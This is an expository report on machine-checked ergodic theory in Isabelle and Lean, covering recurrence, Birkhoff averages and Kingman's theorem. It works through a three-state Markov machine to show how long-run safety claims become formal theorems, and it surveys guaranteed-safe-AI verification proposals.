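# Machine-checked ergodic theory: recurrence, long-run averages and subadditive growth in Isabelle and Lean

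## Background: measure-preserving systems and proof assistants

Ergodic theory studies the long-run behavior of systems whose statistics do not change over time. Its main theorems concern which states a system returns to, what averages over time converge to, and how fast certain quantities grow. Petersen (2018), in *Measure-Preserving Systems*, lists applications from statistical physics and celestial mechanics to information theory and economics. Over roughly the last decade, mathematicians have formalized much of the basic theory in proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal proof against fixed logical rules. This report covers Sébastien Gouëzel's development for the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and the relevant parts of Mathlib, the main community library of the proof assistant Lean.

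### Systems, orbits and averages

A system has a state space X, the set of all states it could be in, and a map T from X to X that moves the state forward by one step. The orbit of a starting state x is the sequence x, Tx, T²x and so on. The state space also has a sigma-algebra, which is a collection of subsets of X closed under complements and countable unions, and a measure μ. The sets in the sigma-algebra are called measurable. The measure gives each measurable set a size, and the size of a union of countably many disjoint measurable sets is the sum of their sizes. If μ(X) = 1, the sizes are probabilities. The map T is measurable if the preimage T⁻¹A, the set of points x with Tx in A, is measurable whenever A is.

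T is measure-preserving if μ(T⁻¹A) = μ(A) for every measurable set A. The preimage T⁻¹A is the event that the state will be in A one step from now, so the equation means that the system is as likely to be in A at the next step as at this one. The state itself can change wildly between steps. As Petersen puts it, equilibrium does not mean stasis, and what happens at time 2 can still depend on what happened at time 1.

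The standard first example is rotation of a circle. Let X be the interval [0, 1) with its ends glued together, let μ be length, and let Tx = x + a mod 1 for some fixed number a. Rotating an arc does not change its length, so T is measure-preserving. If a is a fraction p/q in lowest terms, every point returns to where it started after q steps. If a is irrational, no orbit visits the same point twice, and every orbit spreads evenly around the circle.

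Most long-run claims are about averages along an orbit. Let f be a real-valued function on X, representing a quantity measured at each step. The Birkhoff sum is f(x) + f(Tx) + ... + f(Tⁿ⁻¹x), and the Birkhoff average is that sum divided by n. For the rotation with a = √2 − 1, start at x = 0 and let f be 1 on the arc [0, 1/4) and 0 elsewhere. The Birkhoff sum then counts visits to the arc. The first ten points of the orbit are 0, 0.414, 0.828, 0.243, 0.657, 0.071, 0.485, 0.899, 0.314 and 0.728. Three of them lie in the arc, so the average is 0.3. After forty steps the count is 11 and the average is 0.275. The average converges to 1/4, the length of the arc.

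The irrational rotation is unusually well behaved, because the limit is the same from every starting point. Most theorems in the subject cover only almost every starting point, meaning all points except those in a set of measure zero. Petersen's example of binary digits makes the difference concrete. Let Tx = 2x mod 1 on [0, 1). This map deletes the first binary digit of x and moves the others up one place, so the Birkhoff average of the function that is 1 on [1/2, 1) and 0 elsewhere is the share of 1s among the first n digits of x. For almost every x that share tends to 1/2. For x = 0 it stays at 0 forever, and there are uncountably many other exceptions, which together have length zero. Somebody who deliberately starts the system at one of the exceptions gets no guarantee at all. (The same map shows why the definition uses preimages. T stretches [0, 1/2) over the whole of [0, 1), but T⁻¹[0,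 1/2) consists of [0, 1/4) and [1/2, 3/4), and their total length is still 1/2.)

Theorems about averages also need f to be integrable, which means that f is measurable and the integral of |f| over X is finite.

Many systems are described by a sequence of random measurements, without a map T. Such a process is stationary if any finite batch of measurements has the same joint distribution as the same batch taken s steps later, for every s. Petersen gives the standard way to turn a stationary process into a measure-preserving system. A state is a whole sequence of measurements, T is the shift that moves every entry one place to the left, and μ(E) is the probability that the recorded sequence falls in E. T preserves μ because the process is stationary, so the theorems apply.

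### Four theorems and their dates

Poincaré's recurrence theorem comes from an 1890 paper in *Acta Mathematica*, cited in Lebowitz's *Modern ergodic theory*. Del Vigna's *The Birkhoff Ergodic Theorem* states that if the measure μ is finite and the map T preserves it, then almost every point of any set of positive measure returns to that set infinitely often. The theorem can fail if μ is infinite. For example, the map x ↦ x + 1 on the real line preserves length, but no point of [0, 1) returns to that interval.

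The two classical theorems on the convergence of Birkhoff averages date from the autumn of 1931. According to Karlsson (2014), in *A Proof of the Subadditive Ergodic Theorem*, von Neumann proved his in October, building on a note that Koopman had published in June, and Birkhoff's followed in November. Von Neumann's was not published until 1932. Karlsson also points out that Torsten Carleman had announced a proof of the same result in May 1931, and that most modern works omit him. Von Neumann's theorem states that the squared distance between the average and its limit, averaged over all starting points, goes to zero. Birkhoff's is the deeper result: for an integrable f, the average converges along the individual orbit of almost every starting point. Birkhoff's is usually the more useful theorem for someone who has one running system rather than a large population of copies. If the system is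 ergodic, meaning that its invariant sets all have measure zero or a complement of measure zero, the limit is the same constant for almost every starting point.

Kingman's theorem of 1968 extends Birkhoff's from sums to quantities that only satisfy an inequality. A subadditive cocycle is a family of functions u(n, x) with

u(n+m, x) ≤ u(n, x) + u(m, Tⁿx).

Birkhoff sums satisfy this with equality. The logarithm of the norm of a product of n matrices also satisfies it, because the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. Under an integrability condition, u(n, x)/n converges for almost every x. Karlsson traces the theorem to Hammersley and Welsh's work on percolation, the study of flow through random media, and notes that Furstenberg and Kesten had already proved the case of random matrix products in 1960.

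### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant has a small core program, the kernel, that must accept every theorem. In Isabelle, only the kernel can create a theorem, one inference at a time. In Lean, the kernel checks a finished proof object against the statement. Users have to trust the kernel and the axioms of the logic. Everything else, including search procedures and the person or program that wrote the proof, can be unreliable because the kernel rejects bad proofs. Both systems let an author leave a proof unfinished with the placeholder `sorry`, but a result that depends on one is not proved.

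New work in a proof assistant starts from its library, a collection of definitions and theorems whose proofs the kernel has checked. Nothing has checked that the definitions, or any new statements that use them, mean what a reader thinks they mean. In practice, formal results go wrong through these mismatches.

Theorem names are one source of trouble, because Lean does not check that a name matches its statement. In November 2025, Oettl (2025) posted a draft theorem called `one_imp_four` in *Weak-Mixing (Ergodic Theory)*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server. It was meant to connect definitions 1 and 4 of a property somewhat stronger than ergodicity, but its statement assumes definition 4 and concludes definition 2. This was a slip in a working draft, and the proof was still a `sorry`.

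Definitions can also give misleading results in edge cases. The pushforward of μ along f, written `map f μ` in Lean, is the distribution of f(x) when x has distribution μ. It makes sense only if f is measurable, or at least agrees with a measurable function almost everywhere. Lean's functions must have a value for every input, so Mathlib's *Pushforward of a measure* sets `map f μ` to zero in all other cases. Such an arbitrary value is called a junk value. An earlier version of the definition used zero for every f that was not strictly measurable, but an integrable random variable in Mathlib need not be strictly measurable. If one variable equalled 0 almost everywhere, another equalled 5 almost everywhere, and neither was strictly measurable, both pushforwards were zero, so the equation meant to express "same distribution" held between them. A contributor fixed this in Mathlib's *let measure.map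 work with ae_measurable functions*.

Even the Birkhoff average has such an edge case, at n = 0. When Kudryashov (2023) proposed a definition for Mathlib, one question was whether to allow zero steps, since at a fixed point of the map every average should ideally equal the function's value there. In Mathlib's current definition, the average over zero steps is 0 for every function. This doesn't affect limits as n tends to infinity, but it matters for claims about all n, because they include n = 0.

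### The two libraries

The Archive of Formal Proofs is a refereed collection of developments checked in Isabelle, organized like a journal. Its entry on ergodic theory is Gouëzel's *Ergodic Theory*, dated December 1, 2015, with contributions from Manuel Eberl. The entry's page lists fourteen theory files. The descriptions below follow the table of contents in the accompanying document, Gouëzel's *Ergodic theory in Isabelle*.

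| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| `SG_Library_Complement` | General lemmas missing from the standard libraries |
| `ME_Library_Complement` | Trivial measurable space, pullback algebras |
| `Fekete` | Subadditive sequences of numbers and their limits |
| `Asymptotic_Density` | Upper and lower densities of sets of integers |
| `Measure_Preserving_Transformations` | Basic definitions, Birkhoff sums, factors, natural extension |
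| `Recurrence` | Conservative systems, return times, induced maps, Kac's theorem |
| `Invariants` | Invariant sigma-algebra, Birkhoff's theorem in general |
| `Ergodicity` | Ergodic systems, with Kac's formula and Birkhoff's theorem for them |
| `Shift_Operator` | The shift on an infinite product measure |
| `Kingman` | Subadditive cocycles and Kingman's theorem |
| `Gouezel_Karlsson` | A research result of Gouëzel and Karlsson |
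| `Kohlberg_Neyman_Karlsson` | A theorem of Kohlberg and Neyman |
| `Transfer_Operator` | Transfer operators, and conservativity in terms of them |
| `Normalizing_Sequences` | Growth of normalizing sequences |

The entry depends on HOL-Probability, Isabelle's library of measure-theoretic probability, which `SG_Library_Complement` imports. HOL-Probability builds on HOL-Analysis, which covers measures and integrals. Gouëzel's first file is a long list of facts that belong in those libraries ("In a perfect world, some of these statements would get included"), and it shows roughly how much groundwork such a development needs. The abstract on the entry's web page mentions Poincaré, Kac and Birkhoff but not Kingman, which can mislead anyone searching the archive, since the entry does include the Kingman file.

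Mathlib has no single entry of this kind. Measures, integrals and the pushforward are in the folder `MeasureTheory`. The folder `Dynamics/Ergodic` includes *Measure preserving maps*, *Ergodic maps and measures* and *Radon-Nikodym derivative of invariant measures*. `Dynamics/BirkhoffSum` has *Birkhoff sums*, *Birkhoff average* and *Birkhoff average in a normed space*, whose lemmas were written for the proof of von Neumann's theorem. The theorem itself concerns operators on a Hilbert space, so *Von Neumann Mean Ergodic Theorem in a Hilbert Space* is in `Analysis/InnerProductSpace`.

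### One definition, written twice

Both libraries give a two-clause definition of measure preservation for a map f between spaces that may differ. A dynamical system is the case where the two spaces are the same. The Isabelle definition is in Gouëzel's *Theory Measure_Preserving_Transformations*, and Mathlib's file is partly based on an Isabelle formalization.

| | Isabelle: `f ∈ measure_preserving M N` | Lean: `MeasurePreserving f μa μb` |
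|---|---|---|
| f is measurable | `f ∈ measurable M N` | `measurable : Measurable f` |
| f preserves measure | ``∀A ∈ sets N. emeasure M (f -` A ∩ space M) = emeasure N A`` | `map_eq : map f μa = μb` |

In the Isabelle column, `emeasure M` gives the measure of a set, which may be infinite, and ``f -` A`` is the preimage of A under f. An Isabelle measure M has its own space and sigma-algebra, and the space may be smaller than the type its points belong to. The preimage therefore needs the clause `∩ space M`, which appears so often that Gouëzel introduces a special symbol for the restricted preimage. In Lean the space is the whole type, and the condition is a single equation between measures. The two versions agree because, for measurable f, the pushforward measure of A is the measure of its preimage. Gouëzel proves the Isabelle counterpart of Lean's equation as a lemma.

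The junk value causes few problems here. If f is not measurable even up to a set of measure zero, `map f μa` is zero, so the equation fails unless μb is also zero. The separate measurability clause excludes any remaining non-measurable functions.

The libraries differ more in how they carry hypotheses from one theorem to the next. Isabelle uses locales. A locale is a named package of fixed objects and assumptions, and every theorem proved inside it holds under all of them. Gouëzel sets up four, each adding to the one before:

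- `qmpt`: the measure is sigma-finite (countably many sets of finite measure cover the space), and the preimage of a measurable set has measure zero if and only if the set does.
- `mpt`: T is measure-preserving.
- `fmpt`: the total measure is finite.
- `pmpt`: the total measure is 1.

To use the theorems about `pmpt` for a particular system, one proves that the measure is a probability measure, that T is measurable, and that the preimage of every measurable set under T has the same measure as the set. The drawback of locales is that a theorem's text omits much of what it depends on. Inside these locales a Birkhoff average is `birkhoff_sum f n x / n`, which does not mention T because the locale has already fixed it. In Mathlib the same average is `birkhoffAverage R f g n x`, where R is the number system used for the division, f is the map, and g is the measured quantity, which the Isabelle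 version calls f.

Lean theorems take hypotheses in two ways. `MeasurePreserving` is a structure, here a record of the two proofs in the table, and theorems take it as an explicit argument. Background properties of a space or a measure are typeclasses, which appear in square brackets and whose proofs Lean looks for automatically. A simple form of recurrence in Mathlib, `exists_mem_iterate_mem`, has `[IsFiniteMeasure μ]` in brackets, followed by the explicit hypotheses that f preserves μ and that s is a measurable set (up to measure zero) with μ s ≠ 0. The conclusion is that some point of s returns to s. The bracketed finiteness hypothesis is easy to overlook, but it is the one that x + 1 on the real line fails.

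Oettl's thread began with a proposal to bundle the space, measure and map into one Lean object. Gouëzel, who also works on Mathlib, advised against it. Mathlib's convention is to keep the three separate and state properties of the map. A theorem such as "mixing implies weakly mixing" can then be stated in one line about one map, without building a second bundled system from the first.

Under either convention, the weakest hypotheses allow odd systems, such as those on a space of total measure zero. Gouëzel proves in the lemma `fmpt_null_space` that any measurable map on such a space belongs to `fmpt`. Every claim about almost every point is then true, including contradictory ones. Stating a theorem in `pmpt`, or with `[IsProbabilityMeasure μ]` in Lean, excludes these systems.

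## Stating a long-run safety claim as a theorem

A requirement that a machine be "reliable" might mean that it always recovers from a fault, rarely fails, or never fails. These are different mathematical statements, and a proof of one may not help prove another. Stating any of them formally means choosing a space, a measure, a map T and an exact conclusion.

### A machine with three states

Consider a machine that runs forever and is in one of three states at each step. The chance of each next state depends only on the current one, so the machine is a Markov chain.

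| Current state | Next: Normal | Next: Degraded | Next: Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Degraded | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Failed | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A stationary law for the machine is a set of probabilities p_N, p_D and p_F that one step leaves unchanged. The machine can arrive in Degraded from Normal or from Degraded itself, and in Failed only from Degraded, so

p_D = 0.01 p_N + 0.1 p_D and p_F = 0.1 p_D.

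The first equation gives p_N = 90 p_D. The three probabilities add up to 1, so 90 p_D + p_D + 0.1 p_D = 91.1 p_D = 1. So p_N = 900/911, p_D = 10/911 and p_F = 1/911, or about 98.8%, 1.1% and 0.11%. The remaining equation, for arrivals in Normal, also holds: 0.99 × 900/911 + 0.8 × 10/911 + 1/911 = 900/911.

### From transitions to trajectories

The next state is random, so no map on the three states can describe the machine. The shift construction from the background section avoids this problem by taking whole trajectories ω = (ω₀, ω₁, ω₂, ...) as the points of the space and the shift as T. Only the choice of ω is then random.

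The measure μ comes from the transition table. The probability that a trajectory begins with a given sequence of states is the stationary probability of the first state times the probability of each transition that follows. For Normal, Degraded, Failed, this is 900/911 × 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.001. Adding such products gives the probability of any event that depends on only finitely many steps. Whether the machine fails infinitely often depends on the whole trajectory, so its probability requires a measure on infinite trajectories that agrees with all the finite products.

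The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem guarantees that this measure exists and is unique. Marion (2025), in *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib*, described a Lean proof that is now part of the library. The theorem takes a Markov kernel for each step, which is a rule that assigns each history a probability distribution for the next state. It produces a kernel from starting states to infinite trajectories, and combining this kernel with an initial distribution gives the measure μ. The theorem puts no restrictions on the state spaces, and the rule may use the entire history, although the three-state machine only needs the latest state. Johannes Hölzl had already proved a version in Isabelle, which, as Marion notes, requires the same state space at every step. The three-state machine meets this requirement.

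T preserves μ because the initial distribution is stationary. The preimage under T of "the trajectory begins with x₀, x₁, ..., xₙ" is the event that these states appear at times 1 to n+1. Its probability is a sum over all possible states at time 0, and the equations above reduce that sum to the original product. If the machine instead always starts in Normal, T does not preserve the resulting measure, because the chance of Failed is 0 at times 0 and 1 but 0.001 at time 2.

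Anything true of almost every stationary run is also true of almost every run that starts in Normal. This matters because real machines usually start in a known state. The result holds because μ is a weighted mixture of three measures, one for each starting state, and all three weights are positive. A set of trajectories with μ-measure zero therefore has measure zero under each of the three. Expected values under μ, however, can differ from those for runs that start in Normal.

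Some of the claims below also need the system to be ergodic. Gouëzel's archive entry proves that the shift is measure-preserving and ergodic, but only for sequences of independent, identically distributed entries. The machine's states are not independent, so both properties need a separate proof for the machine. A real system also needs evidence that its statistics are stationary.

### Five claims

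| Informal claim | Exact claim for the machine | What proves it |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps recovering | Almost every run that starts in Normal returns to Normal infinitely often | Poincaré's recurrence theorem |
| Failures are far apart | After a failure, the mean number of steps to the next one is 911 | Kac's formula |
| It is rarely unsafe | In almost every run, the share of time in Failed tends to 1/911, so it is at most ε in the long run if ε ≥ 1/911 | Birkhoff's theorem |
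| Errors die out | In almost every run, (1/n) log of the error's size after n steps tends to a negative number | Kingman's theorem, plus a proof that the limit is negative |
| It never fails | False for almost every run | An invariant, or a bound on the probability of ever failing |

For the recovery claim, let A be the set of trajectories with ω₀ = Normal. A has positive measure and the total measure is finite, so Poincaré's theorem applies, but it covers only runs that start in A. If the machine must get back to Normal from wherever it starts, we can also assume ergodicity, since Gouëzel's lemma `preimages_conull` shows that almost every orbit of a conservative ergodic system reaches any given set of positive measure. Recurrence applies to undesirable states too, and the same argument applied to Failed shows that almost every run fails infinitely often.

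The claim about spacing depends on what counts as a failure. In an ergodic system of total measure 1, Kac's formula gives a mean return time of 1/μ(A) to a set A of positive measure. For Failed that is 911 steps. If the requirement is instead about incidents, meaning stretches of time outside Normal, the right set is the one that marks the start of an incident, which consists of trajectories with ω₀ = Normal and ω₁ = Degraded. Its probability is 900/911 × 0.01 = 9/911, so incidents begin about 101 steps apart on average. Applying the formula to Degraded and Failed together, which have probability 11/911, gives about 83 steps, because it counts every step of an incident after the first as a return that took one step. Both calculations use the formula correctly, and a proof assistant would accept either one.

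For the average claim, let `failed` be the function that is 1 if ω₀ = Failed and 0 otherwise. Its Birkhoff sum counts the failures in the first n steps. In the notation of the Isabelle entry the claim is

`AE ω in μ. (λn. birkhoff_sum failed n ω / n) ⇢ 1 / 911`

and in Lean, with `shift` for T, it is

`∀ᵐ ω ∂μ, Tendsto (fun n ↦ birkhoffAverage ℝ shift failed n ω) atTop (𝓝 (1 / 911))`

`AE ω in μ` and `∀ᵐ ω ∂μ` both mean "for μ-almost every ω". The rest of each line expresses convergence to 1/911 as n tends to infinity. A specification is more likely to ask that the share eventually stay below some tolerance ε:

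`∀ᵐ ω ∂μ, ∀ᶠ n in atTop, birkhoffAverage ℝ shift failed n ω ≤ ε`

Here `∀ᶠ n in atTop` means "for all sufficiently large n". The statement follows from the convergence for any ε greater than 1/911, such as 0.002. ε should leave some slack above 1/911 because the running share keeps fluctuating around that limit. Gouëzel's theorem `birkhoff_sum_small_asymp_pos` implies that in almost every run the share is at or above 1/911 infinitely often.

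The order of the quantifiers also matters, because "sufficiently large" depends on ω and no single n works for all runs. For any n, there is a positive probability that the machine has only cycled through Normal, Degraded and Failed up to step n, in which case about a third of its steps were failures. Bounding that probability at a fixed n requires a finite-horizon theorem.

The claim about errors requires a model of the error as well as the machine's three states. Suppose the machine controls a robot arm, and the error is a vector measuring how far the arm is from where it should be. Each step multiplies this vector by a matrix that depends on the machine's state. If u(n, ω) is the logarithm of the norm of the product of the first n matrices, then u is a subadditive cocycle, and exponential decay means that u(n, ω)/n has a negative limit. Kingman's theorem shows that the limit exists but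 doesn't determine its sign.

If the error is a single positive number, the matrices are ordinary factors. The logarithm of their product is then a Birkhoff sum, and Birkhoff's theorem is enough. Say the error is multiplied by 0.9 in Normal, by 1 in Degraded and by 1,000 in Failed. The limit is

(900 log 0.9 + 10 log 1 + log 1000)/911 ≈ −0.097,

so in almost every run the error shrinks by about 9% per step in the long run. A thousandfold jump at each failure does not prevent this, because the machine spends about 900 steps in Normal for each failure.

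### Why "never" needs different tools

If a system is ergodic and its unsafe set has positive measure, almost every run eventually enters that set, by `preimages_conull`. The three-state machine has only a 0.11% chance of being in Failed at any given step, but it still fails eventually with probability 1. We can prove that almost every run avoids an unsafe event forever only if the event has measure zero. For example, the table gives probability zero to a step directly from Normal to Failed. Such a step could happen at only countably many times, and a countable union of sets of measure zero has measure zero, so almost no run ever makes one.

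The usual way to prove that a system never reaches an unsafe state is to find an invariant, a set of states that contains the starting state, contains no unsafe state, and has no transition leading out of it. By induction on the number of steps, a run that starts in the set stays in it. The argument doesn't use probabilities or stationarity. The three-state machine has no such invariant, since Normal leads to Degraded and Degraded leads to Failed. If Degraded could not lead to Failed, the set {Normal, Degraded} would be an invariant.

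When failure is possible but unlikely, one can try to bound the probability that it ever happens. In a modified version of the machine, Degraded leads to Failed with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a fourth state, Off, which is permanent. The function V is 0.1 at Normal and Degraded, 0 at Off and 1 at Failed. The expected value of V after one step is 0.1 from Normal, 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 from Degraded, and 0 from Off. So until the first failure, V never increases on average. A function like this is called a supermartingale. If the run stops at its first failure, V stays at 1 from then on. V is never negative, so the probability of having failed by step n is at most the expected value of V at that step, which is at most its starting value of 0.1. This holds for every n, so the probability of ever failing is at most 0.1.

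An ergodic theorem would have been useless here because the modified machine's only stationary law puts probability 1 on Off. A statement about almost every stationary run would therefore cover only runs in which the machine is off from the start.

### Every run, almost every run, and on average

The space of trajectories contains a run that stays in Normal forever. This run has probability zero, because each step has probability 0.99 and the chance of n such steps in a row tends to zero. So it is false that every run fails infinitely often, although almost every run does. The space also contains sequences that the machine cannot produce, such as Normal, Failed, Normal, Failed, and so on. An invariant therefore justifies a Lean theorem that begins with a plain `∀ ω` only if a hypothesis restricts ω to sequences that follow the transition table.

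It is a mistake to rely on an almost-every-run guarantee when somebody can influence the run. An attacker who can choose among the possible transitions at each step can make the machine repeat Normal, Degraded, Failed forever, so that it spends a third of its time in Failed. This run has probability zero under μ, so it does not contradict Birkhoff's theorem, but the theorem does not apply when an attacker picks the transitions. An invariant would still hold, because it covers every possible transition.

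An expected value can overstate or understate how much time a particular machine spends in Failed. For the stationary machine, the expected share of time in Failed over the first n steps is exactly 1/911 for every n ≥ 1. This follows directly from Gouëzel's lemma `birkhoff_sum_integral`, which needs only that T preserves μ. If instead one machine in a thousand is broken from the start and stays in Failed forever, and the others never fail, the expected share is 1/1000, which is slightly better. But the actual share is 1 for each broken machine and 0 for every other machine, because this system is stationary but not ergodic.

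The opposite mistake is to infer a small expected value from good behavior in almost every run. The earlier error with factors 0.9, 1 and 1,000 tends to zero in almost every run, yet its expected size grows by about 39% per step. (The growth factor, about 1.39, is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix obtained by multiplying each row of the transition table by the factor for its state.) Rare runs with many failures have errors so large that they dominate the average. If harm is proportional to the error, an insurer of a large fleet of these machines needs to know the expected value, and the negative growth rate does not show that it is small.

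### Who asks for such guarantees

Some of the demand for proofs of this kind comes from AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI systems should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees. Its scheme combines a safety specification, a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, and a verifier that produces the guarantee. The guarantee can be a proof that the system always meets the specification, a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as the verifier does more computation, not as the system runs longer.

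Dalrymple and colleagues give examples of several of the claims above. They suggest that society could limit the number of adverse events per year, which is a long-run rate. They also mention specifications that bound the probability of reaching a state, which need the tools for "never". In a simple empirical example, a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, and they conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is a generous reading of the evidence, because a car whose failures occur independently at exactly that rate has about a 37% chance of passing the test. They point out that the inference could stop holding if other drivers start behaving more aggressively around such cars, in which case the process would no longer be stationary.

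Their formal definition fits the trajectory construction fairly well. A policy chooses actions based on the whole history, which the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem allows. But the world model may return a set of probability distributions for the next step, to cover what the modelers don't know. Each way of choosing from those sets gives a different measure on trajectories, and a safety claim must hold under all of them. If the choice can change from step to step, the process will usually not be stationary, and the ergodic theorems no longer apply directly.

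If the probability that the model is wrong at each step, given that it has been right so far, is at most ε, then a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is 37% after 1,000 steps and below 0.005% after 10,000. The bound tends to zero as n grows, so a long-run guarantee for a system that never stops needs a different kind of assumption about the model.

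Dalrymple went on to direct Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In an interview published as ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said the agency had dropped its plan to fund a team building specialized AI for this work because general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire the necessary abilities anyway. The programme put more effort into its verification tools instead. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, set out in *Safeguarded AI*, starts with cybersecurity and runs to the end of 2027. It calls for specifications such as an upper bound on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

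Ammann lists barrier functions and reach-avoid supermartingales among the certificates that serve as evidence for such specifications. A barrier function describes an invariant numerically. It is at most zero at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state, and no transition takes it from at most zero to positive. A reach-avoid supermartingale extends the argument that used V above to give a lower bound on the probability that a system reaches a goal without first entering an unsafe state.

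## Showing that the system is stationary and ergodic

Recurrence and the existence of long-run averages depend on a measure that T preserves. For the average to be the same in almost every run, the system must also be ergodic. The user has to prove both properties for their particular machine, because no library can supply those proofs.

### Finding an invariant measure

For a finite Markov chain, the stationary law solves a system of linear equations. If P(s, t) is the chance of moving from state s to state t, a law p is stationary when the sum of p(s)P(s, t) over all s equals p(t) for every t. The previous section solved these equations for the three-state machine. Any program can find the solution, because the proof assistant only has to check that three fractions satisfy the equations.

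The previous section showed that the shift preserves the probability of a cylinder, meaning an event that fixes the first few states. The locale `pmpt` requires the same for every measurable set of trajectories. This follows from a uniqueness theorem in both libraries. Two probability measures are equal if they agree on a family of sets that generates the sigma-algebra and is closed under pairwise intersection, and the cylinders together with the empty set form such a family.

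On an infinite state space, solving for an invariant measure may be impossible, but averaging often shows that one exists. Take any starting law and average the laws of the state at times 0 to n − 1. Moving this average forward by one step drops the law at time 0 and adds the law at time n, so the measure of any set changes by at most 1/n. *Invariant Measures for Continuous Maps* proves that if T is a continuous map of a compact metric space, any weak limit of such averages is invariant, and compactness guarantees that one exists.

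Both conditions are needed. For x ↦ x + 1 on the real line, which isn't compact, the averages move off to infinity. For a discontinuous example, let T halve every positive x in [0, 1] and send 0 to 1. An orbit spends at most one step in each of the intervals (1/2, 1], (1/4, 1/2] and so on, and never returns to 0. By Poincaré's theorem, an invariant probability measure would have to give {0} and each of these intervals measure zero. These countably many sets make up the whole space, so no such measure exists.

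An existence proof also gives no numbers. It cannot show that an unsafe set has measure below 0.002.

### Ergodicity in the two libraries

A measurable set A is invariant if T⁻¹A = A. An orbit that starts in A then stays in A, and an orbit that starts outside stays outside. Gouëzel, in *Theory Invariants*, collects these sets in a sigma-algebra called `Invariants`. Gouëzel, in *Theory Ergodicity*, then defines the locale `ergodic_qmpt` by adding one assumption to `qmpt`:

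`⋀A. A ∈ sets Invariants ⟹ A ∈ null_sets M ∨ space M - A ∈ null_sets M`

The assumption is that every invariant set or its complement has measure zero. The other ergodic locales combine this assumption with those listed in the background section. For Lean, Nash (2022) proposed three similar definitions in *Ergodic maps / measures*, and Mathlib now has all three.

| Condition on T and μ, besides the one on invariant sets | Isabelle | Lean |
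|---|---|---|
| None | | `PreErgodic` |
| T respects sets of measure zero | `ergodic_qmpt` | `QuasiErgodic` |
| T preserves μ | `ergodic_mpt` | `Ergodic` |
| T preserves μ, finite total measure | `ergodic_fmpt` | `Ergodic` with `[IsFiniteMeasure μ]` |
| T preserves μ, total measure 1 | `ergodic_pmpt` | `Ergodic` with `[IsProbabilityMeasure μ]` |

`ergodic_qmpt` and `QuasiErgodic` are not quite equivalent. Isabelle requires that a set have measure zero if and only if its preimage does, while Lean only requires that preimages of null sets be null. Suppose a system has two states, On and Off, each with measure 1/2, and T sends both to Off. The preimage of {On} is empty although {On} has measure 1/2, so this system is not in `qmpt`. But it is `QuasiErgodic` in Lean, because its only invariant sets are the empty set and the whole space.

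In Lean, plain `Ergodic` also allows infinite measures. The map n ↦ n + 1 on the integers, where each integer has measure 1, is ergodic, but no orbit returns to 0. Gouëzel therefore proves facts such as `preimages_conull` in a locale that also assumes the system is conservative, and shows that every system in `ergodic_fmpt` is conservative.

Textbooks differ on whether an invariant set A must satisfy T⁻¹A = A exactly or only up to a set of measure zero, and UCLA's *MATH 275B notes* define both kinds of set. For a single map the choice makes no difference. If A is only almost invariant, let B be the set of points whose orbits eventually stay in A. B is exactly invariant, since dropping the first step of an orbit doesn't change whether it eventually stays in A, and Gouëzel proves that B differs from A only by a set of measure zero. When Kudryashov raised the question for Mathlib in 2024, it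 was unclear whether the two versions also agree for actions of uncountable groups.

Ergodicity is useful mainly because it makes invariant functions constant almost everywhere. Let f be a measurable real function with f(Tx) = f(x) for every x, on a space of positive measure. For each rational d, the set where f ≥ d is invariant, so either it or its complement is null. These sets shrink as d grows. They can't all be null, because together they cover the space, and they can't all have null complements, because no point belongs to all of them. So there is a number c such that f ≥ d almost everywhere for every rational d < c, and f < d almost everywhere for every rational d > c. The rationals are countable, so the exceptions together form a null set, and f = c almost everywhere.

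Gouëzel proves that invariant functions in an ergodic system are constant almost everywhere, even for functions into much more general spaces, by using a countable basis of open sets instead of intervals. Mathlib's *Functions invariant under (quasi)ergodic map* has several versions of this result with different measurability assumptions. In both libraries, the function only needs to be invariant almost everywhere. The limit in Birkhoff's theorem, in general a conditional expectation, is invariant, so it is constant almost everywhere in an ergodic system.

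### A stationary machine that is not ergodic

The previous section described a system in which one machine in a thousand is stuck in Failed forever. Suppose the chance of being stuck is 1/911 instead, and otherwise the machine stays in Normal forever. The probability of Failed at every step is then the same as for the three-state machine, but the share of time in Failed is either 0 or 1 in every run, so it never tends to 1/911.

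The set of runs that start in Failed is invariant and has measure 1/911, so the system isn't ergodic. Birkhoff's theorem still applies, but the long-run fraction of time spent in Failed is 1 in runs that start there and 0 in the others. The ergodic form of Kac's formula fails too, since a machine stuck in Failed returns there after one step, not 911.

Measurements at a single time cannot distinguish the two designs. An inspector who checks 9,110 machines at once should expect to find about ten in Failed under either design. Pairs of consecutive steps can distinguish them, because a three-state machine is never in Failed twice in a row, while the stuck machine has a 1/911 chance of being in Failed at both steps. Long records of individual machines can too, because a three-state machine has a better than 99.99% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 steps.

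### Finite chains

A finite chain is irreducible if it can eventually get from any state to any other. The three-state machine is irreducible, but the stuck machine is not. For a stationary finite chain, irreducibility implies ergodicity, and the proof is short enough to formalize by hand.

Let A be an invariant event, and let h(s) be the probability of A for a run that starts in state s. Since A = T⁻¹A, a run is in A exactly when the same run without its first state is in A. So h(s) is the average of h over the possible next states. A failed machine always moves to Normal, which gives h(Failed) = h(Normal). The row for Normal gives

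h(Normal) = 0.99 h(Normal) + 0.01 h(Degraded),

so h(Degraded) = h(Normal) as well. Thus h is constant, and the constant must be μ(A). For a general irreducible chain, look at a state where h is largest. All its possible successors must have the same value, and so must theirs, until the argument has covered every state.

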